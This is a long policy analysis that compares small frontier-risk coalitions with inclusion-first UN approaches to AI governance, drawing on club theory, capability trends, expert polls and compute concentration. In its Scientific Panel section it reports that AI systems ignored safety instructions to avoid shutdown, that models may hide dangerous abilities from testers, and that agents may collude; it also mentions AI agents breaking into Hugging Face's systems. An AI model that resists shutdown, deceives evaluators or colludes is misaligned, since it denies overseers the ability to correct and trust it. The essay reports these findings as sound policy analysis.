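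Groups that call for "red lines" can disagree about where to draw them. Ethics advocates mostly want to restrict uses, such as police face recognition, that may need very little computing power. Safety researchers often want limits based on what a model can do, even if it has never been released. A law could include both kinds of limit. Both require someone other than the developer to examine the system, and the American framework of June 2026 leaves that examination voluntary.

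## The rival case for small groups focused on frontier risk

Outside examiners of a frontier model need access that only the developer's home government can compel, and they will see information that the developer's competitors would pay for. Advocates of small groups see this as a reason to begin with the few governments that host frontier developers. Most of these advocates accept wide membership but don't want to wait for it before starting.

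### Why start with a few

Supporters of small groups point out that most of the computing power needed to build frontier AI is in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover nearly all frontier development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to make it safe.

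Supporters of small groups also think there is little time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI system good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Until recently, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But someone who thinks 2027 is far too early can still accept the weaker premise that severe harm may come before 193 governments agree on how to prevent it.

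Small groups should also decide faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. They argue that the agreement stays most flexible if few parties have to consent to a change.

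Companies' need for secrecy also favors small groups. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster. A company that limits what one chosen evaluator can publish is unlikely to open its files to a team that answers to every government in the world.

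Supporters of small groups disagree about whom to include. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips among trusted partners and keep those chips from adversaries. Scher and colleagues want China on the council. Democracies would find it easier to trust one another with test results, but their coalition would leave out the second-largest producer of AI. A council of the United States and China would include the two largest producers but couldn't rely on trust at all, so Scher and colleagues want each side to be able to check the other's compliance itself.

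### How a club works

The promise that others can join later depends on their having a reason to join. Economists have studied this problem through the theory of clubs, which are voluntary groups whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) gives four conditions for a successful club: there is something worth sharing, each member gains more than it pays, members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and no member wants to leave.

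Nordhaus was trying to solve free-riding in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. In his simplest model, where countries differ only in size, a government that thinks only of its own people sets a carbon price of

τ = θ × γ

where γ is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide and θ is the country's share of world output. If the damage is $25 and the country produces a tenth of world output, the government charges $2.50. Ten equal countries that all reason this way will make a tenth of the effort that would be best for them jointly.

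Purely voluntary alliances hardly improve on this. As an alliance grows, its members agree on higher carbon prices, until each would do better by leaving and benefiting from the others' emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's model, the only stable alliances have two or three members.

His solution is a penalty unrelated to carbon. Members would put a uniform tariff of perhaps 2% on all imports from non-members. He estimates that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it stayed out of a club that everyone else had joined. The tariff also benefits the countries that impose it, which makes the threat credible.

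*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* tested the idea in a more detailed trade model. Every country ended up complying, but the choice of founders still affected how much emissions fell. The club achieved between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut, depending on whether its founders were the European Union alone, the EU and the United States, or the EU, the United States and China.

Nordhaus argues that bargaining over how to divide a club's gains makes the club unstable, which is a problem for supporters of benefit-sharing. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and two countries can overturn any new division in the same way. He would instead excuse the poorest countries from membership duties until their incomes rose. Clausing, Aldy and colleagues, in *Global climate cooperation after 2024*, prefer to set lower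 carbon prices for poorer members and attract them with finance and technology. In AI governance, Nordhaus's approach would roughly mean exempting a country like Malawi from the rules, while theirs would mean helping it to meet them.

### Trade penalties for weak AI rules

Trager, Kreps and Harack apply the idea to AI in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. A few major states would found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards. The organisation would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether each government has adequate AI rules and enforces them. To earn a certificate, a government would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps stop selling them specialised chips. If Germany had a certificate and Brazil didn't, a Brazilian company could not sell tractors with AI steering in Germany,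 so Brazilian exporters would have a reason to lobby for better AI rules at home.

The full proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, borrows from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and action against money laundering. The aviation and shipping bodies fit the inclusion-first position fairly well, since both are UN agencies with nearly universal membership, and only the money-laundering body began as a small group of countries.

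Rewards could work alongside penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a joint project that would develop or buy advanced AI and offer safe access to countries that agree to regulate it more strictly.

AI suits a club better than climate does in one respect, which is that members can withhold the benefits from outsiders. The United States can refuse to sell a country chips, whereas no one can exclude a country from a cooler planet. But governments won't concede much for a benefit that one member can cancel for all the others in a day. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Open Chinese models also weaken the threat of exclusion by giving outsiders an alternative.

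A more serious difference is that partial success may be worth very little to an AI club. A climate club that achieves 68% of the ideal cut does a lot of good. If an AI club stops 68% of the projects that might lose control of their systems, one of the remaining projects could still cause a disaster. An AI club therefore needs to include nearly every state capable of building dangerous systems, though it could do without most other states.

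### How far AI moves between meetings

The argument from urgency is that AI capabilities are growing quickly relative to the UN's meeting schedule. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double nearly three times, or grow roughly sevenfold, in the ten months between the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 and the second, due in May 2027.

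The UN's Scientific Panel gave a slower estimate in its preliminary report, with a doubling every four to seven months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR) | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| 4 months (Scientific Panel, fast end) | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| 7 months (Scientific Panel, slow end) | 1.4 | 2.7 times |

In November 2026 the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At METR's rate of improvement, they will manage tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks, by the time diplomats meet in New York.

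The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Sevenfold growth in time horizons therefore doesn't make a model seven times as capable, let alone seven times as dangerous.

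Small groups also meet infrequently. G7 leaders hold one regular summit a year, which at METR's rate leaves time for a tenfold increase. The summits that began at Bletchley have become less frequent, with six months between the first two and about a year between the third and fourth. Urgency is a better argument for employing year-round technical staff than for inviting fewer countries to summits.

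### The record of the small groups

Setting up such staffs is probably the best thing the small groups have done. The Bletchley summit of 2023 led to new AI safety institutes on several continents, as Chesterman notes. After the Seoul summit, institutes and similar offices formed an international network whose ten founding members included Kenya. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, a kind of access no UN body has. The American institute has since added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

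At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Many published safety frameworks, but several missed the deadline of the next summit, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

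The political interest behind this work didn't last. In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The Paris summit that February was about "AI action", and Chesterman reports that many attendees found it more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign its final declaration.

The G7 has concentrated on disclosure. Its Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers and then a reporting framework under which companies voluntarily describe how they manage risk. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, alongside a ministers' meeting. When G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a month later, they didn't mention the process in any of their texts.

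The G7 leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented and say the summit's subjects included supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The leaders' most concrete commitments on AI concerned children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age. These commitments are useful but not closely related to frontier risk. The case for small groups is that they can deal with catastrophe quickly, but the G7 has not recently used its size for that purpose.

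Britain now wants to try a larger group, the G20. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the European Union and the African Union are both members, about half of the UN's member states are represented in the G20, directly or indirectly. The compact is only a plan so far, and it would not be binding even if the G20 adopted it.

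### Replies from the inclusion-first camp

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, answered Amodei within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan welcomes Amodei's support for binding tests but objects that the dangers Amodei describes don't stop at a coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would also kill people outside the coalition, including in some of the countries with the weakest health systems. Developers could also move to countries that require no tests.

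Scher and colleagues accept much of this, and write that a halt must extend to all countries. Their plan would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, so a university in Nairobi with a slightly larger cluster would have to admit inspectors.

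Ryan also argues that verification requires "visibility where the risks actually sit". This is a strong argument for including China but a weaker one for universal membership, because most states have nothing comparable to inspect.

The second reply is that countries resent rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits that a coalition might choose to hand out. Even *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which argues that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first, concedes that a club may find it harder to recruit other countries later. China has already used this resentment by presenting itself, at the launch of its World AI Cooperation Organization, as a partner to poorer countries, in contrast to an exclusive club.

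Clubs can attract outsiders. By 2024 nine countries outside the OECD, including Brazil and Argentina, had signed up to its AI principles, and the G7's Hiroshima process had attracted a Friends Group of 54 states and the EU, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But nine in five years is slow, and joining a Friends Group requires almost nothing of a government. Developing countries don't object to clubs as such. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) classifies the BRICS statement on AI as a club text, like the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

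The strongest reply is that small groups haven't bound their own members. The Seoul promises, the Hiroshima reports and the American testing arrangements are all voluntary. A treaty might not change this as much as its supporters hope. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers a deal among NATO members and China, predicts that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Large forums also struggle to bind powerful members. Ryan notes that the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of negotiations.

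### Starting small and opening up

Several proposals call for a few states to start early and for membership to widen later. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ryan cites as a model of broad participation, is a precedent for this approach. The United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before a committee of 18 nations in 1967, and other governments won some changes before the treaty opened to all states in 1968.

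*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases leading to an international AI agency. Safety institutes would first evaluate frontier models and then strengthen their network. Governments would next use the AI summits to agree on safeguards. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance and finally test inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on advanced chips would be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan depends heavily on the summits in its middle phase, but they have since turned to other subjects.

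Ryan would instead begin with a General Assembly process on how to verify what frontier developers are doing. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would be central to setting the standards for testing. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. This gives outsiders influence while the rules are still being written, but it also gives the United States and China time to build several more generations of models before the rules exist.

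The terms on which latecomers join matter as much as when they join. Trager and colleagues want countries to earn certification by meeting shared standards. They also hope to give affected communities worldwide a voice, but their summary doesn't explain how later members could change those standards. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join their agreement and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. They would let the Executive Council expand, but expect the new seats to go to states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Most of the G77 could therefore join without getting a vote on the limits that applied to them.

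## How the inclusion-first camp weighs frontier risk

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI began with the people AI might harm, whereas advocates of small groups begin with whichever danger could do the most damage. The body called a complete and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand" because the technology and its uses change too quickly. By 2026 the UN's own scientists were writing much more directly about catastrophe, but most governments of developing countries had changed their positions less.

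### Asking who is vulnerable

The Advisory Body wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where they are, and who should be accountable for the harm. It sorted dangers by whether they threaten individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. A conventional risk assessment instead starts with a hazard, such as faulty software, and estimates its likelihood and potential harm.

The group used children as its worked example. An assessment of a chatbot across all its users might rate addictive design as a moderate problem. Starting with children led the group to more specific demands, including a compulsory assessment of how a system affects children and a ban on using them as subjects for AI experiments.

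The method also counts the harm of going without AI. The group's list of economic vulnerabilities includes both overuse and underuse of AI, as well as dependence on other people's technology. The same assessment therefore covers a patient misled by a bad diagnostic program and a patient whose clinic can't get a good one. Lists of frontier risks rarely include harm from lack of access.

But the method is poorly suited to harm that falls on everyone at once. If a company lost control of a system that could shut down power grids worldwide, the answer to "who is vulnerable?" would be "everyone", which doesn't help an official set priorities. The Advisory Body's list covers parts of a catastrophe. It puts AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems under individual health and safety, and the stability of critical infrastructure under the economy, but it has no entry for humans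 losing control of AI. An engineered pandemic would appear as separate health, security and economic problems, and nobody would be responsible for assessing them together.

Asking about vulnerability still helps prepare for a catastrophe. A pandemic that began with the misuse of an AI model would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospital beds. The method can show where to put vaccines and ventilators, but it helps much less in deciding what a laboratory in San Francisco must do before it releases a model.

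### The expert poll of May 2024

The Advisory Body also commissioned a poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, the experts said how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

| Harm from AI | Very concerned | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 51% | 78% |
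| Use in armed conflict by states | 46% | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 48% | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 42% | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 38% | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 33% | 65% |
| Human rights violations | 37% | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 29% | 61% |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 32% | 58% |
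| Environmental harm | 26% | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 27% | 54% |
| Harm to workers | 22% | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 16% | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 11% | 38% |

Loss of human control falls under unintended autonomous actions, which ranks near the bottom. The poll still shows concern about this danger among experts outside the frontier laboratories. Two in five respondents were concerned or very concerned that such harm would get substantially worse within 18 months, and only 14% were not concerned at all.

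The 18-month horizon matters even more. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a disaster is 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year. The chance is about 0.02% over 18 months but about 10% over ten years. This expert could truthfully answer "not concerned" and still consider loss of control the most important problem in the field. The question also combined likelihood and severity in one rating, so it couldn't separate a nearly certain, moderate harm from an unlikely, enormous one.

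The 18 months ended in November 2025. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the following summer, so even a respondent who had predicted that incident would have had no reason to report it. In a later expert survey that asked about 2025 to 2030, dangerous AI capabilities tied for fourth place. The two surveys used different questions and categories, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The sample was broad but not random. The organisers invited people from the networks of the UN technology envoy and the Advisory Body, then invited others to improve the balance. People already involved in the UN's work on AI may worry more than other experts about inequality and less about runaway systems. Answers also varied by region and gender, and the Advisory Body took this as a reason to include many kinds of people when defining shared risks.

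When asked in an open question who was most likely to suffer harm, 46 of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer named the Global South and 43 named marginalised communities. A few wrote "everyone".

### An agency in reserve

The Advisory Body recommended only light institutions, but it wrote that if the risks of AI became more acute, governments might need an institution with the power to monitor, verify and enforce.

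The Advisory Body did not specify what would trigger this reserve clause, such as a number of deaths, a dangerous capability or a kind of incident, and it gave nobody the job of deciding when to reopen the question. Its plan for an AI office did list "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" as an early priority for the policy dialogue. When Secretary-General António Guterres opened that dialogue in Geneva two years later, he was still asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their risks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

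On an ordinary reading of the clause, the risks have become more acute since September 2024. AI agents have broken into another company's computers during a test, and some leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Someone who thought the case for an agency was unproven in 2024 should at least reconsider it.

The political conditions have changed less. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal that called for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposed exploring an international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported it at its launch, according to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI. But President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, and the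 United States, whose laboratories an agency would most need to inspect, opposes any global governance of AI.

Without a trigger, the reserve clause allows governments to act but does not require them to discuss whether they should. A better clause might require the next Dialogue to consider inspections if independent testers found that a model could copy itself to outside computers without permission. This would still depend on the tests being reliable, which the UN's scientists doubt.

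### What the Scientific Panel found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting. The Panel warned that the gap between AI's fast-growing capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The danger is partly misuse and partly loss of control. Advanced models may let people with little training carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. The Panel also found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is growing. In laboratory experiments, some systems ignored safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel added that interactions among several AI agents may create new risks, such as collusion. Unintended actions and interactions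 among AI systems, which came last in the 2024 poll, were central to the Panel's warning about catastrophe two years later.

Testing is a weak defence. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models may also detect when they are being tested, and one that can also deceive could hide a dangerous ability until after its release. Examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception may help, but outside testers can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access.

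The Panel did not say how likely a catastrophe is. Its statement that science can't guarantee safety is much weaker than a forecast of disaster, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall either. But engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear and add a safety margin, and the Panel's evidence suggests that nobody can yet do the equivalent for an autonomous AI system. The experiments on shutdown are less conclusive, because researchers often set up such situations to provoke bad behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because the damage was real and unplanned.

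The Panel's other main warning was that governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, they may be too late to act. The Panel called this the "evidence dilemma". For example, it reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A careful study that began in early 2025 and took eighteen months would have described models that few people still used.

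Tanner and colleagues report that the Panel's co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Guterres did call for action, telling governments "do not wait" at the report's launch (UN News, 2026).

The evidence dilemma is a good argument against demanding proof of catastrophe before acting, but it doesn't show which measures would do more good than harm. Waiting can cause harm, but so can mistakenly banning a useful technology, and poor countries might bear much of the harm from a ban. The dilemma most clearly supports cheap, reversible steps that produce better evidence, such as compulsory incident reports and outside testing. It gives less support to a long halt in development, which would need a separate argument about how likely and how severe the danger is.

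The Panel's report connects severe risk with inequality. The Panel thinks the Global South is especially exposed to AI misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These concerns go well beyond the older UN account, in which developing countries' main problem was a lack of access to AI. Some participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues credited the report with extending the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security.

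Campaigners have moved in a similar direction. After the Geneva meeting, the five coalitions that had asked for attention to human rights also asked for red lines against AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The same list included mass surveillance and social scoring.

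### What the consultation ranking measures

Before the Dialogue, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported on the opening day that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The question on the form makes it harder to tell whether this reflects a division between states that want AI and a wider public that fears it.

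The form, visible in the OECD's submission (2026), listed the seven themes that the General Assembly had set for the Dialogue, and respondents could select up to four. Nobody had to choose between safety and capacity-building, and the published order most likely reflects how many respondents ticked each theme. Suppose 90 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety, while 80 of 100 companies ticked safety and 78 ticked capacity-building. The two groups would have different top themes but nearly identical views. Neither IT-Online nor Tanner and colleagues give percentages, so the real gap could be tiny or very large.

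The form also asked which themes were priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". This asks what an organisation plans to work on, which may differ from what it fears most. A ministry in Malawi might be very worried about a laboratory losing control of its AI but have no way to engage with the problem, whereas it can run a training programme. Capacity-building is also the theme on which a poorer government can most reasonably hope for help from the UN.

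The "safety" theme, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was equally broad, and the United Nations later grouped it with making different countries' rules compatible. A respondent who had never thought about loss of control could have ticked it out of concern about faulty medical software or online fraud. The ranking therefore can't show that most non-government respondents put frontier risk first.

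The ranking also doesn't show a division between North and South. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Unless very few of the civil society suggestions came from those regions, many of the people who chose safety probably live in developing countries. The more likely division is between governments and their own citizens' organisations. But respondents were self-selected, so the submissions are not a representative sample of public opinion in any country.

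The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue reported some agreement and described AI as promising for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Hardly any government would object to this, partly because it leaves open what to do when the aims conflict.

### Safety and access as rivals

People in the inclusion-first camp weigh safety and access in three main ways. Some see the two aims as competing for attention, some as complementary, and some as the two sides of a possible bargain.

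Nigeria's government has come close to treating inclusion and frontier risk as competing concerns. Jahangir and Hendrix report that in September 2026 Vice President Kashim Shettima told the General Assembly that his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health, education and farming. Ethics campaigners who think talk of extinction diverts attention from present harm make a related argument, though they are more sceptical of AI's benefits.

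Attention is limited, especially for small delegations, but spending on safety does not explain why so little money goes to capacity-building. In his Geneva speech, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. The money governments would save by not testing frontier models would hardly change that ratio. Guterres put safety first among his four priorities and capacity third, and asked governments for both.

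Slowing frontier development also need not take away the uses Shettima described. The Advisory Body wanted its proposed fund to pay for shared computing that could train small and medium-sized models, for example to advise farmers in their own language. A limit on the largest training runs would not restrict these projects. It might still delay some benefits, since developers often use large models to improve small ones, but a farmer who has no AI adviser today would gain more from access to an existing model than from a California company building a better one.

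The rivalry is most serious over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A country can use them without the developer's permission and keep sensitive data at home. But the developer can't see how people use the model or stop them from misusing it, and users can remove its safeguards. The Panel's report compares different kinds of release and rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as almost none for open-weight models and highest, though still insufficient, for closed models.

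This conflict gets worse as models improve. An open model that translates school textbooks is useful to a government and poses little danger. One that could help someone attack the national power grid would endanger that same government, and nobody could recall it. A sensible policy would bar developers from publishing the weights of models above a set level of capability, although this again requires tests that people can trust.

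### Safety and access as complements

The more common view at the UN is that inclusion and reducing frontier risk support each other. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) sets out a single UN-centred system for preventing major global risks from AI and giving countries equal chances to develop and use it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the study for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, with contributors from companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. The Global South Alliance likewise asked the Dialogue for both red lines and a way of tracking whether money for capacity-building arrives.

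The aims can appear together in a shared framework, but whether they help each other in practice depends on what kind of capacity a country builds.

Language skills are an example of capacity that improves safety. The Panel reports that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It adds that a scam in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile payment service, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not cover. A testing team in Nairobi that works in Swahili could therefore find weaknesses that the developer's staff missed, and fixing them would protect people in other countries too. Better hospitals and stronger computer security would also limit the damage from an attack, whoever built the AI used in it.

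The Advisory Body wanted its global fund to link access to computing power with safety. The computing power the fund paid for could come with shared tools for testing security and safety, so small developers would not have to build their own. This would make ordinary AI projects safer at little extra cost.

Capacity-building does much less to prevent an accident at a frontier laboratory. Even an excellent training course in Malawi can't give a regulator the legal right to examine an American company's model before release, and small models for farmers don't help anyone control large ones. The idea that the aims complement each other is therefore well supported for everyday failures and many kinds of misuse, but poorly supported for loss of control.

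Some kinds of capacity could add to the danger, because the skills and computing power that let a team adapt a model to a local language would also let it remove the model's safeguards. This is a reason to teach safety alongside technical skills. The case for withholding the skills is weak, since people in richer countries already have them.

### Safety in exchange for access

A third approach treats the aims as terms of a deal, in which developing countries support limits on dangerous AI and get reliable access to useful AI in return. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, came close to this in September 2026. He told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. Dar's condition is reasonable, because a pause that left today's leading companies in control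 of the only advanced models could make their position permanent.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they may share in peaceful nuclear technology. States that already have the weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A bargain over AI would be harder. Under the nuclear treaty, the countries that receive technology also give up an option that others fear. In AI, the United States and China would have to provide most of the access and also accept most of the restraint.

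Developing countries have some things to offer. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals in speeches to the General Assembly that month. Other governments could promise not to host developers trying to escape safety rules elsewhere. That promise has modest value while frontier models require enormous data centres in a few countries, but it will matter more if dangerous systems become cheaper to build. Governments can also offer legitimacy. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that rules for a technology that affects every state should be ones that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". Countries that helped to write a rule may be more willing to enforce it, though legitimacy is hard to exchange for a fixed amount of computing power.

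The form of access also creates a problem. It is usually safest for users to reach a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, monitors misuse and can cut off anyone responsible for it. But a government that relies on such a service can lose it suddenly, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026. Downloading the weights would protect the government from that loss, but it would also remove the controls that the deal was meant to protect.

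According to Tanner and colleagues, Guterres called in Geneva for developing countries to have "locked-in access". Several countries could provide this by jointly hosting a monitored model under a contract that no single government could cancel. Users could still lose access for proven misuse, but not because of a trade dispute. The United States would have to give up some of its power to withhold technology. Governments in the Global South would have to accept outside monitoring of their AI use, which many of them consider an infringement of sovereignty.

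## Is concentrated AI capability itself a catastrophic risk?

Under a bargain that trades safety for access, the concentration of AI is an unfairness for which leading countries could compensate the rest. A stronger version of the inclusion-first case is that this concentration is itself dangerous. Global Issues reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "a handful of countries or companies" cannot govern AI. The United Nations Scientific Panel warned that concentrated capability could enable "authoritarian capture". That warning goes further than the worry about unequal control that 74% of experts expressed in the Advisory Body's 2024 poll, since a world can be very unequal without suffering a catastrophe.

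The argument needs four premises:

1. A few actors hold most of the world's AI capability.
2. That capability gives them decisive economic, military or political power, or soon will.
3. The institutions that normally restrain powerful people would fail to restrain them.
4. The result could be severe and very hard to reverse.

The "few actors" can be states, firms, or people inside a single firm or government.

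| Where power concentrates | How it could end in catastrophe | Main check today |
|---|---|---|
| Among states | One state coerces or conquers the others | Rival powers, allies and chip suppliers |
| Among firms | A company grows too powerful for any government to restrain | Competition, courts and regulators |
| Inside a firm or government | A small group seizes control of a state | Staff who refuse, leak or resign, and elected legislatures |

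A policy can reduce one kind of concentration and increase another. If the US government took over the leading American laboratories, private firms would lose power, but whoever ran the merged project would gain a great deal. Sending advanced chips to twenty more governments would spread capability among states, but it might help some of those governments crush their opponents at home.

### Who holds the capability

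The United Nations panel reported that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. A database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, shows the same split, but it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. Epoch considered the overall distribution broadly representative, though the exact shares are uncertain because companies report their equipment unevenly.

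A company in Paris can rent chips in Texas over the internet, so a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. But American officials can order the operator to cut that company off. The Panel writes of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", which depends on where the machines are and whose law applies to them.

Ownership by firms is nearly as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. These companies rent much of it to others. A lot of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the leading frontier laboratories, though Epoch AI thinks these laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

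The supply chain for chips is even more concentrated, but in several places. The United Nations panel lists three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market for one step: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing, and Nvidia in the United States for design. The United States can't build frontier AI without ASML and TSMC, which gives its partners some leverage over it, but few G77 members have anything comparable.

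Counts of published models probably understate the lead of the top companies. The Panel counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would give outsiders even less idea of how far ahead the companies are.

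### How much power it gives

Computer security offers the best evidence that a lead in AI can bring power over others. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the United Nations panel. Advanced models also found previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic and other developers gave only selected organisations access to these models. Those organisations could repair their own software first, while governments without access had to wait for others to find the flaws in theirs.

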